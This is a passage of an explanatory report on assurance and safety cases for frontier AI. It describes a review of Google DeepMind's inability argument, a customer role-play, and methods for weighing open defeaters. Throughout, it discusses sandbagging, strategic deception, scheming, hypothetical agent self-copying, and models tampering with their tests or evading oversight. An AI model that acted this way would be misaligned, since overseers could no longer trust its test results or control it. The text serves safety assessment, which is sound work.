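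The reviewers' first counter-case is against relying on the tests. It combines six arguments, any one of which they say would be enough if it were strong. Besides sandbagging and the narrowness of the tests, they object that Google DeepMind relied almost entirely on one kind of evidence without arguing that it was sufficient. They also note that systems able to cause severe harm usually have to keep their probability of failure to around one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

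The one-in-a-billion argument is the most sweeping of the six. If it is right, no set of behavioural tests could justify deploying a highly dangerous model. Google DeepMind could reply that this standard comes from industries such as aviation and that nobody has agreed to apply it to AI models. The objection that nine tests measure the same thing would be harder to dismiss.

In the second counter-case, the reviewers argue that the company had not justified its reliance on human oversight. Phuong and colleagues don't specify who checks the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. People who check AI output may also trust it too much, grow tired of false alarms or face more output than they can read. Many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, which a group of employees is less likely to do. Oversight may also weaken over time if AI helps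 write the software that monitors AI.

The third counter-case is about the organization around the model. An airline doesn't rely on tests of the finished aircraft alone, and the reviewers want similar evidence about how an AI company works. They list four things that could invalidate good test results:

- The company updates the model without repeating the tests.
- The testing software has faults, or the model itself has interfered with it.
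- Commercial pressure leads managers to weaken the safeguards.
- The staff lack the training or the safety culture to notice problems.

Anthropic's four incidents during cybersecurity tests suggest that faults in test software deserve this attention. But Phuong and colleagues wrote about a model's abilities, and much of this evidence would normally come from other parts of a company. The missing evidence matters most if Google DeepMind treated their argument as the full justification for deploying the model.

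### Whether the standard was fair

The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case was meant to support a deployment decision or was a research exercise. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which summarizes the company's safety tests, cites the case. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published that September, calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and illustrative, and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The reviewers say they held the case to the standard for a deployment decision and deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe.

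Google DeepMind could therefore say that the reviewers held a piece of research to a standard it was never meant to meet. Its later report on Gemini 3 Pro weakens that defence, because there the company used the inability argument to dismiss a worrying finding about a model it was releasing. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

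The new results were similar to the old ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. It did better than the 2.5 models on two of the situational awareness tests and much worse on a stealth test called Oversight Pattern. The company ran these tests on a similar earlier version of the model and expected the final version to perform about as well. A reviewer would want to know why a generally stronger model did so much worse on Oversight Pattern, since the drop could come from chance, a change in how the model approaches such tasks, or sandbagging.

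The reviewers also praised the tests as thoughtful and commended the decision to make them public. They found the case more explicit about its reasoning and its own weaknesses than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field, not a problem unique to Google DeepMind. Publishing the case made the review possible, and the reviewers worried that criticism might discourage other companies from publishing theirs.

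Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Its framework has changed, but there is no sign that the review was the reason. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a version from 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, merged the misalignment category with the one for AI that carries out AI research.

### A customer tries to use the case

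In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* used the same safety case in a role-play set at an invented company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that share a workspace with people, and its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Four people with backgrounds in fields such as safety engineering and philosophy played safety experts and decision-makers for 12 weeks. Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield co-wrote both this study and the April review, so the study isn't independent confirmation of the review's findings.

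The team first asked whether RobotCorp could use Google DeepMind's case as a ready-made part of its own, as engineers do with cases for purchased components. It could not, partly because many of the defeaters were still open. The case's definition of harm was also unsuitable, because a loss far below $1 billion would be a disaster for RobotCorp. RobotCorp's own limits rule out a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

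The remaining problem was that Google DeepMind argued its model could not cause severe harm under Google's oversight, but a customer gets the model without that oversight. The study therefore suggests that the inability argument was really a control argument. Similarly, if Agent A cannot copy itself only because its developer's staff watch the network, that bound doesn't hold when a customer runs the agent elsewhere.

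RobotCorp's new main claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm in the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. The team allocated half of that to human malice and a quarter each to mistakes and scheming, so scheming gets 1 in 40,000. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' software or through RobotCorp's other systems, such as its finances. The draft allows the full 1 in 40,000 for the software route, which leaves nothing for the other. The team acknowledges that it has not yet divided the allowance between the two.

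### Why the weight moved to other safeguards

The team collected 18 defeaters for RobotCorp's case and gave each a status and a severity. Eleven concern the inability argument, four concern oversight and three concern the case as a whole. The team rated six as high severity. The table shows eight of the 18.

| Part of the case | Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversight that works on people may not work on AI, which differs in speed and volume of output | Superseded | Low |
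| Oversight | The agent may act faster than overseers can respond | Unresolved | High |
| Oversight | The main features of the code checks may all fail for the same reason | Open | High |
| Inability | A model that recognizes a test may change its behaviour | Open | High for this part only |
| Inability | Tools, memory and accumulated context may add stealth | Open | High |
| Inability | The situational awareness tests are narrow and may measure something else | Open | Moderate |
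| Whole case | Nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 | Open | Moderate |
| Whole case | Using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Open | High |

The team has closed only the superseded defeater, by withdrawing the claim it challenged. That claim, an assumption RobotCorp had inherited, was that oversight works as well on AI as on employees. Nobody had put a number on this or said what measurement would test it, so the team could not prove it wrong. In the team's view, an argument that cannot be proved wrong gives a safety case no support.

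They replaced it with a claim that engineers can test. RobotCorp would plant harmful changes in its software and measure what share its checks catch. The checks must not raise so many false alarms that the developers can't work, and they must succeed against an adversary who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the whole review process. Every change must correspond to an approved requirement, several independent tools must examine it on systems the agent can't alter, and another tool must look at all the agent's changes together.

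The new checks removed several defeaters at once. The team had found ten related to oversight, including some inherited from the review. Four of them, such as the concern that reviewers can't read everything the agent writes, depended on the assumption that a human reviewer can outdo the agent. The new checks don't rely on that assumption. Sandbagging also matters less because the checks examine the code the agent writes rather than its test scores.

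RobotCorp has a further safeguard that Google DeepMind's argument lacks, which is a set of physical limits on the robots that no software can override. These limits should prevent injuries even if harmful code gets through, and they serve the same purpose as removing the network for Agent A. The team kept the inability argument as extra support but expects to remove it, and admits that it makes little sense to include an argument it calls flawed in the rest of the document.

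Relying more on other safeguards did not make RobotCorp's case complete. The team has not yet collected evidence that the checks work or decided what share of harmful changes they must catch. There is no established practice for analysing an agent's changes together, so nobody knows how well that check should perform. Planted changes may also be easier to catch than real ones.

### Simplifications that are not "true enough"

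The study also tried finding defeaters by starting from the simplifications in an argument. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for a statement that isn't literally true but is true enough to help people understand something. For example, a railway map may show a winding line as straight, but passengers can still use it to find where to change trains. Safety cases contain many such simplifications, and their writers may forget about them.

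The team looked for every place where the inherited argument treats one thing as if it were another, and asked whether the difference matters for RobotCorp's decision. They found four candidates:

- Stealth in an AI is equivalent to stealth in a human.
- Oversight works as well on AI as on people.
- Situational awareness consists of exactly three parts: knowing facts about AI models, using those facts, and seeking new ones.
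- A model that lacks stealth or situational awareness also lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm.

None of the four claims was true enough. The team had already replaced the one about oversight, and the other three became defeaters. This search works particularly well for arguments by analogy, because the writers have to say how the two things are alike.

The team found two more gaps, neither obvious from the argument itself, by comparing their draft with British government guidance on employees who betray their employers. The guidance treats capability, opportunity and motivation as the conditions for malicious behaviour, and the draft had little about motivation because it assumed that the agent had harmful goals. It also left out the possibility that the agent might influence RobotCorp's employees.

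Because so many defeaters were still open, the team changed the decision that the case was meant to support. RobotCorp's head of product development now decides whether to pay for building the safeguards and gathering the missing evidence, rather than whether to deploy the agent. A wrong decision would cost money but would not expose anyone to an unsafe robot.

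## How much should open defeaters lower confidence?

The team in the RobotCorp exercise rated the severity of each open defeater but did not work out how much all of them together should lower confidence in the main claim. People have proposed very different ways to do this. An open defeater might block anyone from relying on the claim until someone resolves the doubt. It might subtract from the probability that the claim is true. Or it might cap confidence in the claim, however strong the other evidence is.

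Suppose Agent A's developer has resolved every doubt except the one about the ten-minute limit, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent could copy itself in a longer run. Depending on the method, the bound is unsupported, about 90% certain, or about 98% certain.

### Blocking the claim

Under Assurance 2.0, the strictest approach, an open defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result with a logic in which a claim is true, false or uncertain. If the side-claim that justifies a step is true, the sub-claims determine the main claim's value. If the side-claim is false or uncertain, the main claim is uncertain, even if every sub-claim is true.

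Their example is a program that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. On a set of test photographs, it finds cracks about as well as human experts do. The developer wants to claim that it also does as well as experts who inspect the structure up close. The open defeater is that experts may find more cracks in person than in photographs, which leaves the main claim uncertain even though the test results are clear.

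Hafver and colleagues let an assessor call a claim true only if the knowledge behind it is strong. The evidence must be representative and point clearly in one direction, its interpretation must be uncontroversial, its source must be trustworthy, and the methods must be sound. Agent A's 60 attempts aren't representative, because ten-minute runs don't represent a weekend of use. But an assessor may treat a claim as an assumption if somebody can enforce it. The developer could therefore add a timer that stops every run after ten minutes, and make the bound conditional on the timer.

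This approach prevents a developer from offsetting a serious doubt with favourable evidence, but it gives a case with one trivial open defeater the same result as a case with ten fatal ones. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty, and they treat "uncertain" as a signal to keep working. They have not yet tested the method on real cases. They also show how to express their rule as a probability formula, but warn against using it because the numbers would look more precise than the knowledge behind them.

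### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

A developer who wants a numerical confidence estimate can use one of two rules from Bloomfield and Rushby. Both rely on the requirement in Assurance 2.0 that the sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ and the side-claim W together guarantee the main claim.

The product rule multiplies the confidence in each part:

P(argument holds) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

This is correct if the parts are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change the assessor's confidence in the others. It is also correct without independence if each figure is the confidence in that part given that the earlier parts are true. Bloomfield and Rushby think that people assessing a sound case effectively supply such figures, because they judge each part assuming the rest of the case holds.

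The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the chance that each part is false. The argument fails if at least one part is false, and the chance of that can't be greater than all the separate chances added together:

P(argument fails) ≤ [1 − P(W)] + [1 − P(S₁)] + … + [1 − P(Sₙ)]

Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives the lowest confidence consistent with the figures, whether or not the doubts are independent. The sum is exact only if no two parts can be false at the same time, because otherwise it counts the overlap more than once. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it is exact when the doubts are independent. Two independent doubts of 10% each give a 19% chance that at least one is justified, not 20%.

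The two rules nearly agree when the doubts are small. Four parts at 99% confidence each give 96.1% by the product rule and 96% by the sum of doubts. The results diverge when the doubts are large or there are many of them.

### The seven-day claim

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on an example with an invented claim and invented probabilities. The claim is that a developer will detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The sub-claims allow one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown.

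| Part of the argument | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day, given the evidence | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Side-claim about that evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days, given the evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Side-claim about that evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Staff take the system offline within one day, given the evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Side-claim about that evidence | 0.7 | 0.3 |
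| Side-claim that the activities follow each other without delay | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The product of the seven confidence figures is about 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, and subtracting that from 1 gives a confidence of −0.5. Since a probability can't be negative, Barrett and colleagues set it to 0.

They then asked how confident the developer would have to be in each part to reach 95% overall. With seven equal parts, the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p is about 0.9929. The product rule requires p^7 = 0.95, so p is about 0.9927. Either way, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about the future, such as whether managers will really shut down a profitable system. These seven parts are only a fragment of a case, and an argument with 100 equal parts would need about 99.95% confidence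 in each.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that rests on three sub-claims and a side-claim, each with 99% confidence, which gives 96% confidence in the claim. If each of those four parts rests on four more at 99%, confidence in the top claim falls to 85%. With two more levels, it falls below 10%. A more thorough case may therefore get a worse score, as can also happen when people count eliminated defeaters.

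Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a longer argument often has smaller steps, which deserve more confidence. In aviation, for example, the standard for less critical software lets developers argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements, while more critical software needs a set of detailed requirements in between. This adds evidence that could be wrong, but engineers can check two short steps much better than one long one. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore let assessors adjust the calculated figure by a factor that reflects how well a step is justified. This is reasonable, but the result then depends partly on the choice of that factor.

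The 0.17 also shouldn't be taken literally because it is the chance that the whole argument holds, and the claim can be true even if the argument fails. For example, if the developer takes two days to detect an attack, the first sub-claim is false, but the developer still meets the seven-day limit if it then revises the safety case in three days and shuts the system down in one. To estimate the chance that the claim is false, the developer also needs to know how likely the claim is to be true when the argument fails.

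### The ceiling from a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a formula for this. They were interested in catastrophes with tiny estimated probabilities, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. When a scientific report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

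P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's estimate. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same point about an election model that gives the incumbent a more than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Most of the remaining doubt should be about whether the model is wrong.

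Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to roughly estimate how often arguments are flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Serious flaws are probably more common, since many never lead to a retraction.

One of their examples is a safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which put the risk of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The analysis turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if the Earth hadn't survived, nobody would be here to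 observe that. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

The same formula works for an open defeater. Suppose Agent A's developer has an argument which, if sound, puts the chance of a successful copy during six months of use at 0.001. There is a 10% chance that the defeater about longer runs holds. If the developer knows nothing about what would happen then, it has to allow for the worst case, in which a copy is certain:

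0.001 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1009, or about 10%

If the developer has reason to think that a copy would have only a 20% chance of happening, the total is much lower:

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0209, or about 2.1%

Because of the second term, the chance of a copy would still be 2% even if further work reduced the 0.001 to zero, so confidence in the bound could not exceed 98%. To raise that ceiling, the developer has to investigate the defeater or limit the damage if it holds. The more modest claim about Agent A, that the chance of a copy in six months is below 0.1%, would require at least 99.5% confidence that the defeater doesn't hold, because 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001.

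Ord and colleagues accept that, when a risk estimate is moderate, a flaw in the argument can just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. When the estimate is extremely low, however, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument nearly always raises the overall risk estimate. Any argument might be flawed, so some doubt always remains, but they note that a second, independent argument reduces it. If the tests of Agent A have a 10% chance of misleading the developer and an independent argument about the firewall has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both fail is 0.5%.

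The chance of a violation if the argument fails is the hardest figure to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what the corresponding figure should be for the Large Hadron Collider. The developer of Agent A is in a slightly better position because it can investigate how many customers leave the agent running for days and what the network would allow the agent to do.

### Attempts and six-month periods

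The 20% in this example is the chance of at least one successful copy in six months, given that the defeater holds, rather than the success rate of a single attempt. If r is the success rate per attempt and customers' use leads to n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)^n. With 1,000 attempts, a 20% chance corresponds to a success rate of only about 1 in 4,500. Sixty tests would almost certainly produce no successful copy at that rate, even if every run lasted all weekend.

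Bloomfield and Rushby keep these quantities apart in their work on aircraft software. They first estimate the chance that the software has any dangerous fault at all, and then the chance that a fault, if there is one, causes a failure on a particular flight. Applied to Agent A, the chance that the agent gets through n attempts without a successful copy is:

0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − r)^n

The 0.9 is the chance that the defeater doesn't hold. For simplicity, it leaves out the small risk that remains even if the argument is sound.

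| Attempts in six months | Chance of a copy if the defeater holds | Overall chance of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 8.9% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% |

The overall chance never exceeds 10%, because more attempts can't give the agent an ability it lacks. A developer could easily overestimate this chance by averaging the success rate per attempt, which gives 10% of 1 in 4,500, or 1 in 45,000. Treating 100,000 attempts as independent chances at that rate gives an 89% chance of a copy instead of 10%.

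That protection applies to only one system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if regulators certify ten types of aircraft with 90% confidence in each, they should expect one of them to have a dangerous fault. The same would be true of a developer that released ten new agents, each with a 10% chance of a serious open defeater.

A record of safe use can also increase confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a new type of aircraft starts with a small fleet, and each period without a failure helps to justify a larger fleet. This works less well for AI agents. Unlike aircraft software, an agent may hold back unsafe behaviour for a time, such as during testing. It may also receive a new tool that makes its earlier record less relevant.

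### One cause behind several defeaters

When a case has several open defeaters, their combined effect depends on whether they have a common cause. Suppose Agent A's case has three, each with a 10% chance of being true: the test tasks were wrong, the scoring script missed successes, and the log viewer hid successes.

| How the three doubts are related | At least one holds | All three hold |
|---|---|---|
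| No two can hold together | 30% | 0% |
| They are independent | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| One cause produces all three | 10% | 10% |

If one engineer wrote all three pieces of software, the last row may be closest to the truth. The developer's argument needs all three pieces to work, so a shared cause raises the chance that the argument holds to 90%, compared with 72.9% by the product rule and 70% by the sum of doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a reasonable estimate to lie between the results of their two rules, but this one is higher than both.

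The effect is the opposite when a developer relies on backups. Suppose Agent A could escape only by getting past three separate barriers. The chance that all three fail is 0.1% if they are independent and 10% if one mistake could disable them all. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that may keep programs apart both in memory and in time, but rely on the same operating-system kernel for both. A developer who assumes independence will therefore tend to be too pessimistic about a chain of claims and too optimistic about backups.

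### Fifty simulated experts

All these calculations need a probability for each defeater, and nobody has a record of how often such defeaters turn out to hold. The usual alternative is to ask experts. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they simulated 50 of them with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The simulated experts had 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

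The estimates came from simulated experts using the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the estimates became similar enough. The final figure gave more weight to experts whose answers changed less between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues first tried the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The simulated panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters and closer to how often the events actually happened. The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in a published safety-case template about cyberattacks would hold.

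| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermines the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores hide real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% |

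When Barrett and colleagues ran the process ten times, the estimates usually varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. They present this as an advantage over human experts, whose estimates can vary widely. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The good result on Metaculus is not very reassuring either, because those questions had definite answers. A defeater in a template has no outcome to check against, since it depends on what a particular developer does about it.

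The estimates also look odd when combined. If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they expect a developer to deal with most of the defeaters before finishing a real case. Still, seven figures this similar for such different problems suggest that the model's estimates each amount to a vague "probably".

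The experiment is also out of date. Models in late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini and might give better reasons for their estimates. The 19% for scheming is probably the least useful figure now, because recent models often reason about whether they are being tested. Barrett and colleagues recommended relying on human experts for now, with or without help from AI.

### Numbers that make no sense

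Better estimates won't help if the method that combines them is unsound. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities), six used theories that separate disbelief in a claim from lack of knowledge about it, and one used weighted averages. Proponents had mostly supported their methods with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed those examples slightly to see whether the answers stayed plausible.

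They found implausible results for nine of the 12. For the other three, they lacked a published example that they could reproduce and adapt. Some of the failures are striking:

- In an argument about 21 hazards, they replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested it was still there. The score for the safety of the whole system fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, because the evidence about other hazards masked the problem.
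- They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score fell from 0.765 to 0.079.
- In another method, they varied the confidence that engineers had found all the hazards. At 99.9%, confidence that the system was safe came to 90%. At 0.1%, it was still 86%.
- A third method rated a hazard log as highly trustworthy although two hopelessly incompetent engineers had written and checked it. The method asked whether there was information about their competence, and there was.

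Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods mix measuring confidence in an argument with implicitly judging whether it makes sense. In Assurance 2.0, people judge soundness first and calculate probabilities only for arguments that pass. This deals with the first example, because they wouldn't calculate a probability for an argument with strong evidence of a remaining hazard. The product rule also handles the third example well, because if the list of hazards has only a 0.1% chance of being complete, the result can't exceed 0.1%.

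The second example is harder to dismiss. The product rule gives consistent results if the analyst's doubts about 19 small hazards together match the doubt about one large one. But an analyst who habitually writes "99%" for anything that looks well supported will get 99% for the single hazard and about 83% for the 19 (0.99^19 ≈ 0.826). Bloomfield and Rushby said in 2024 that they still intended to try Graydon and Holloway's examples on their own method.

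Graydon and Holloway anticipated other replies. Defenders might say that the failures are rare special cases, but showing this would require studies of typical analysts and arguments, and nobody had done any. Defenders might also say that decision-makers need some measure of confidence and have nothing better. Graydon and Holloway answered that an untested number can be worse than an untested verbal judgement, because readers are more likely to trust the number.

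They also suggest three tests for a method. Different people should get similar results from the same argument, different acceptable arguments about the same system should get similar scores, and systems with lower scores should have more accidents. The simulated experts do fairly well on the first test, but it is the easiest to pass because, as Graydon and Holloway note, a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable.

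Many people who work with assurance cases share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Research on these methods continues. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, note that widely used notations for safety cases still have no agreed rules for deriving confidence from an argument. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. One of the 12 methods Graydon and Holloway examined was built on the same ideas, and they found a counterexample to it.

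Bloomfield and Rushby attach little meaning to their own final figure and use it mainly to compare versions of a case or find its weak parts. Barrett and colleagues came to the same view after trying the method. This is probably the right use for now. The calculation for Agent A shows that running more ten-minute tests would hardly change the risk estimate of 2.1%, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

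### Does eliminating a defeater raise confidence or restore it?

For Goodenough, eliminating a defeater raises confidence, whereas in Assurance 2.0 it only restores lost confidence. The figures for Agent A show how both can be right. While the defeater about longer runs is open, confidence that no copy will be made is 97.9%. If the developer runs longer tests and rules the defeater out, confidence rises to 99.9%.

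A developer who had already allowed for the possibility was at 97.9% confidence and is now at 99.9%. A developer who had never thought of it started at 99.9%, dropped to 97.9% when a reviewer raised it, and is now back at 99.9%.

A third possibility is that confidence ends up lower than it was at the start. Suppose a reviewer notices the nightly backup of Agent A's weights within an hour. The developer quickly eliminates this defeater by excluding the weights from the backup. But because the developer missed something obvious, it should now think it more likely that it has missed other things. Conversely, confidence can end up higher if the reviewer finds only an obscure defeater after weeks of searching. Neither a count of eliminated defeaters nor a rule that restores the earlier state accounts for how hard the defeater was to find.

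### Which defeater to investigate first

Even rough probabilities can help a developer decide where to start. Barrett and colleagues propose beginning with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that would require the largest changes to the system or the case if they held. A major redesign can make other work useless, so it is better to find out early that one is necessary. They rank the remaining defeaters by a score:

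score = (probability that the defeater holds + impact) / effort

Impact is how much refuting the defeater would raise confidence in the top claim. The developer can also weight each of the three quantities.

They apply this to two defeaters of the seven-day claim. The first is that new kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks in the past. Refuting it would raise confidence in the claim from 0.17 to 0.25, an impact of 0.08. With a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6, it scores 1.38. The second is that managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure. With a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, it scores 0.85. The developer should therefore look into undetected attacks first.

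A weakness of the formula is that it adds probability and impact. In this example, the impact is so small that it barely affects the scores, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. A defeater that almost certainly holds but hardly matters could therefore rank above one that is less likely but disastrous. Changing the weights can reduce this problem, but multiplying probability by impact would address it directly. If a developer fixes whatever it finds, investigating a defeater removes a risk roughly equal to the chance that the defeater holds times the chance of a violation if it does. Dividing this by the days of work gives a simple ranking. The figures below are invented.

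| Defeater for Agent A | Chance it holds | Chance of a copy if it does | Risk removed | Days of work | Risk removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can start the copy in the nightly backup | 20% | 10% | 2% | 2 | 1% |
| The scoring script missed a success | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% |
| The agent can copy itself in longer runs | 10% | 20% | 2% | 10 | 0.2% |
| The agent failed its tests on purpose | 5% | 40% | 2% | 40 | 0.05% |

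Three of these defeaters carry the same risk, but the backup takes only two days to check. The scoring script comes second even though it is probably fine, because checking it takes a day and a mistake in it would be serious.

Deliberate failure comes last only because it takes so long to investigate, which could also be a reason to start on it at once, alongside the quicker tasks. If the developer found that Agent A had been hiding its abilities, it would probably stop relying on tests and remove the agent's network access, and the ten days of longer runs would have been largely wasted. Barrett and colleagues advise looking early for anything that could force a redesign, which would move this defeater to the top. They also note that their score treats defeaters as independent, although one test may settle two of them and one repair may make another irrelevant.

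## Does looking for defeaters find real problems?

Investigating defeaters takes days of work, so Agent A's developer would want to know whether the search finds real problems or only produces a longer document. People who have tried it on industrial systems report that it does find real problems. But most of them work for companies that use the method or sell help with it, so their reports need careful reading.

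### What BlackBerry QNX found

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system for safety-critical products such as cars. Between 2010 and 2016, it prepared six rounds of assurance cases for the system, each with one version for outside auditors and another, with probabilities, to convince its own safety engineers. The auditors accepted all six. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), an account from inside the company, reports that when the engineers used eliminative argumentation for the 2018 certification, they found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed.

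Some of the problems were technical and others were in the company's procedures. The engineers fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others would take longer to fix, so QNX sent 13 concession requests to its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it isn't fully following part of a standard and explains how it will correct this.

The problems came out largely because the engineers changed the question they asked. For example, QNX requires programmers to run an automatic check on each code change and publish the results when they submit the change for review. In earlier years, the engineers asked whether programmers followed this rule. The programmers said they did, and a random sample of reviews seemed to confirm it. In 2018, the engineers instead asked whether anybody could think of a time when a programmer hadn't followed it. Some programmers recalled that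 when a reviewer sent code back for correction, its author didn't always publish new results with the corrected version. The programmers had worried about this for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

People who nearly always follow a rule can honestly say that they follow it, whereas the second question is about the exceptions. Agent A's developer could similarly ask its testers whether they remember any of the 60 attempts being hard to score, instead of asking whether they scored the attempts properly.

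Hobbs gives two more examples. QNX sends customers a regular document about bugs that could affect safety, and the engineers suggested that it might be incomplete, inaccurate or late. They couldn't immediately eliminate the last doubt, and found that the document was sometimes late. The company now tracks delivery dates every quarter. The engineers also doubted the company's tests of how the system copes with random errors, and found that the artificial errors in these tests didn't fully resemble real ones.

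This is good evidence that the earlier cases had missed real problems, because a company has little reason to invent 13 shortcomings and report them to its certifier. It is weaker evidence that finding them required eliminative argumentation. Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found all three of these problems, though they hadn't. Nobody at QNX prepared a 2018 case in the old way for comparison, so some of the discoveries may have come from taking a fresh look at a familiar system. The benefit may also have come mostly from the new question, which any auditor could ask without drawing a diagram of defeaters.

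Hobbs doesn't list all the problems or rate their severity, and describes the one about code checks as arguably unimportant. Hobbs says the engineers eliminated most of the doubts they raised, but not how many they raised, so readers can't work out how much effort it took to find each real problem.

### The Large Hadron Collider

A study of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, gives more of these numbers. The collider sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel, and a stray beam could badly damage it. A protection system watches for escaping particles and, if necessary, diverts both beams into a large block of graphite. It must do this within 400 microseconds of a failure.

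*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes how three engineers and a doctoral student built an eliminative argument for this protection system from public documents. The engineers worked for Critical Systems Labs, a company that specializes in assurance cases. The argument has 506 nodes, including 105 defeaters, and took about 92 working days, roughly as much effort as the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. The team sorted the defeaters by how well the documents dealt with them. Three senior CERN experts then corrected the argument and the sorting.

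| How the documents dealt with the defeater | Team's count | Count after CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| Described it and its safeguards precisely | 13 | 23 |
| Described it, but its safeguards were not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
| Addressed the risk without describing it in detail | 24 | 14 |
| Did not explore it | 6 | 3 |
| Left the risk without a safeguard | 9 | 7 |
| The defeater was not relevant | 3 | 1 |

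After the review, ten relevant defeaters were either unexplored in the documents or had no safeguard there. Viger and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for finding real doubts. The team had considered 102 defeaters relevant, and CERN agreed about all of them, a precision of 100%. The experts found six that the team had missed: two that it had dismissed as irrelevant, three that it had written as claims, and a new one about the system processing the beam's energy incorrectly. The team had therefore found 102 of 108, a recall of 94%.

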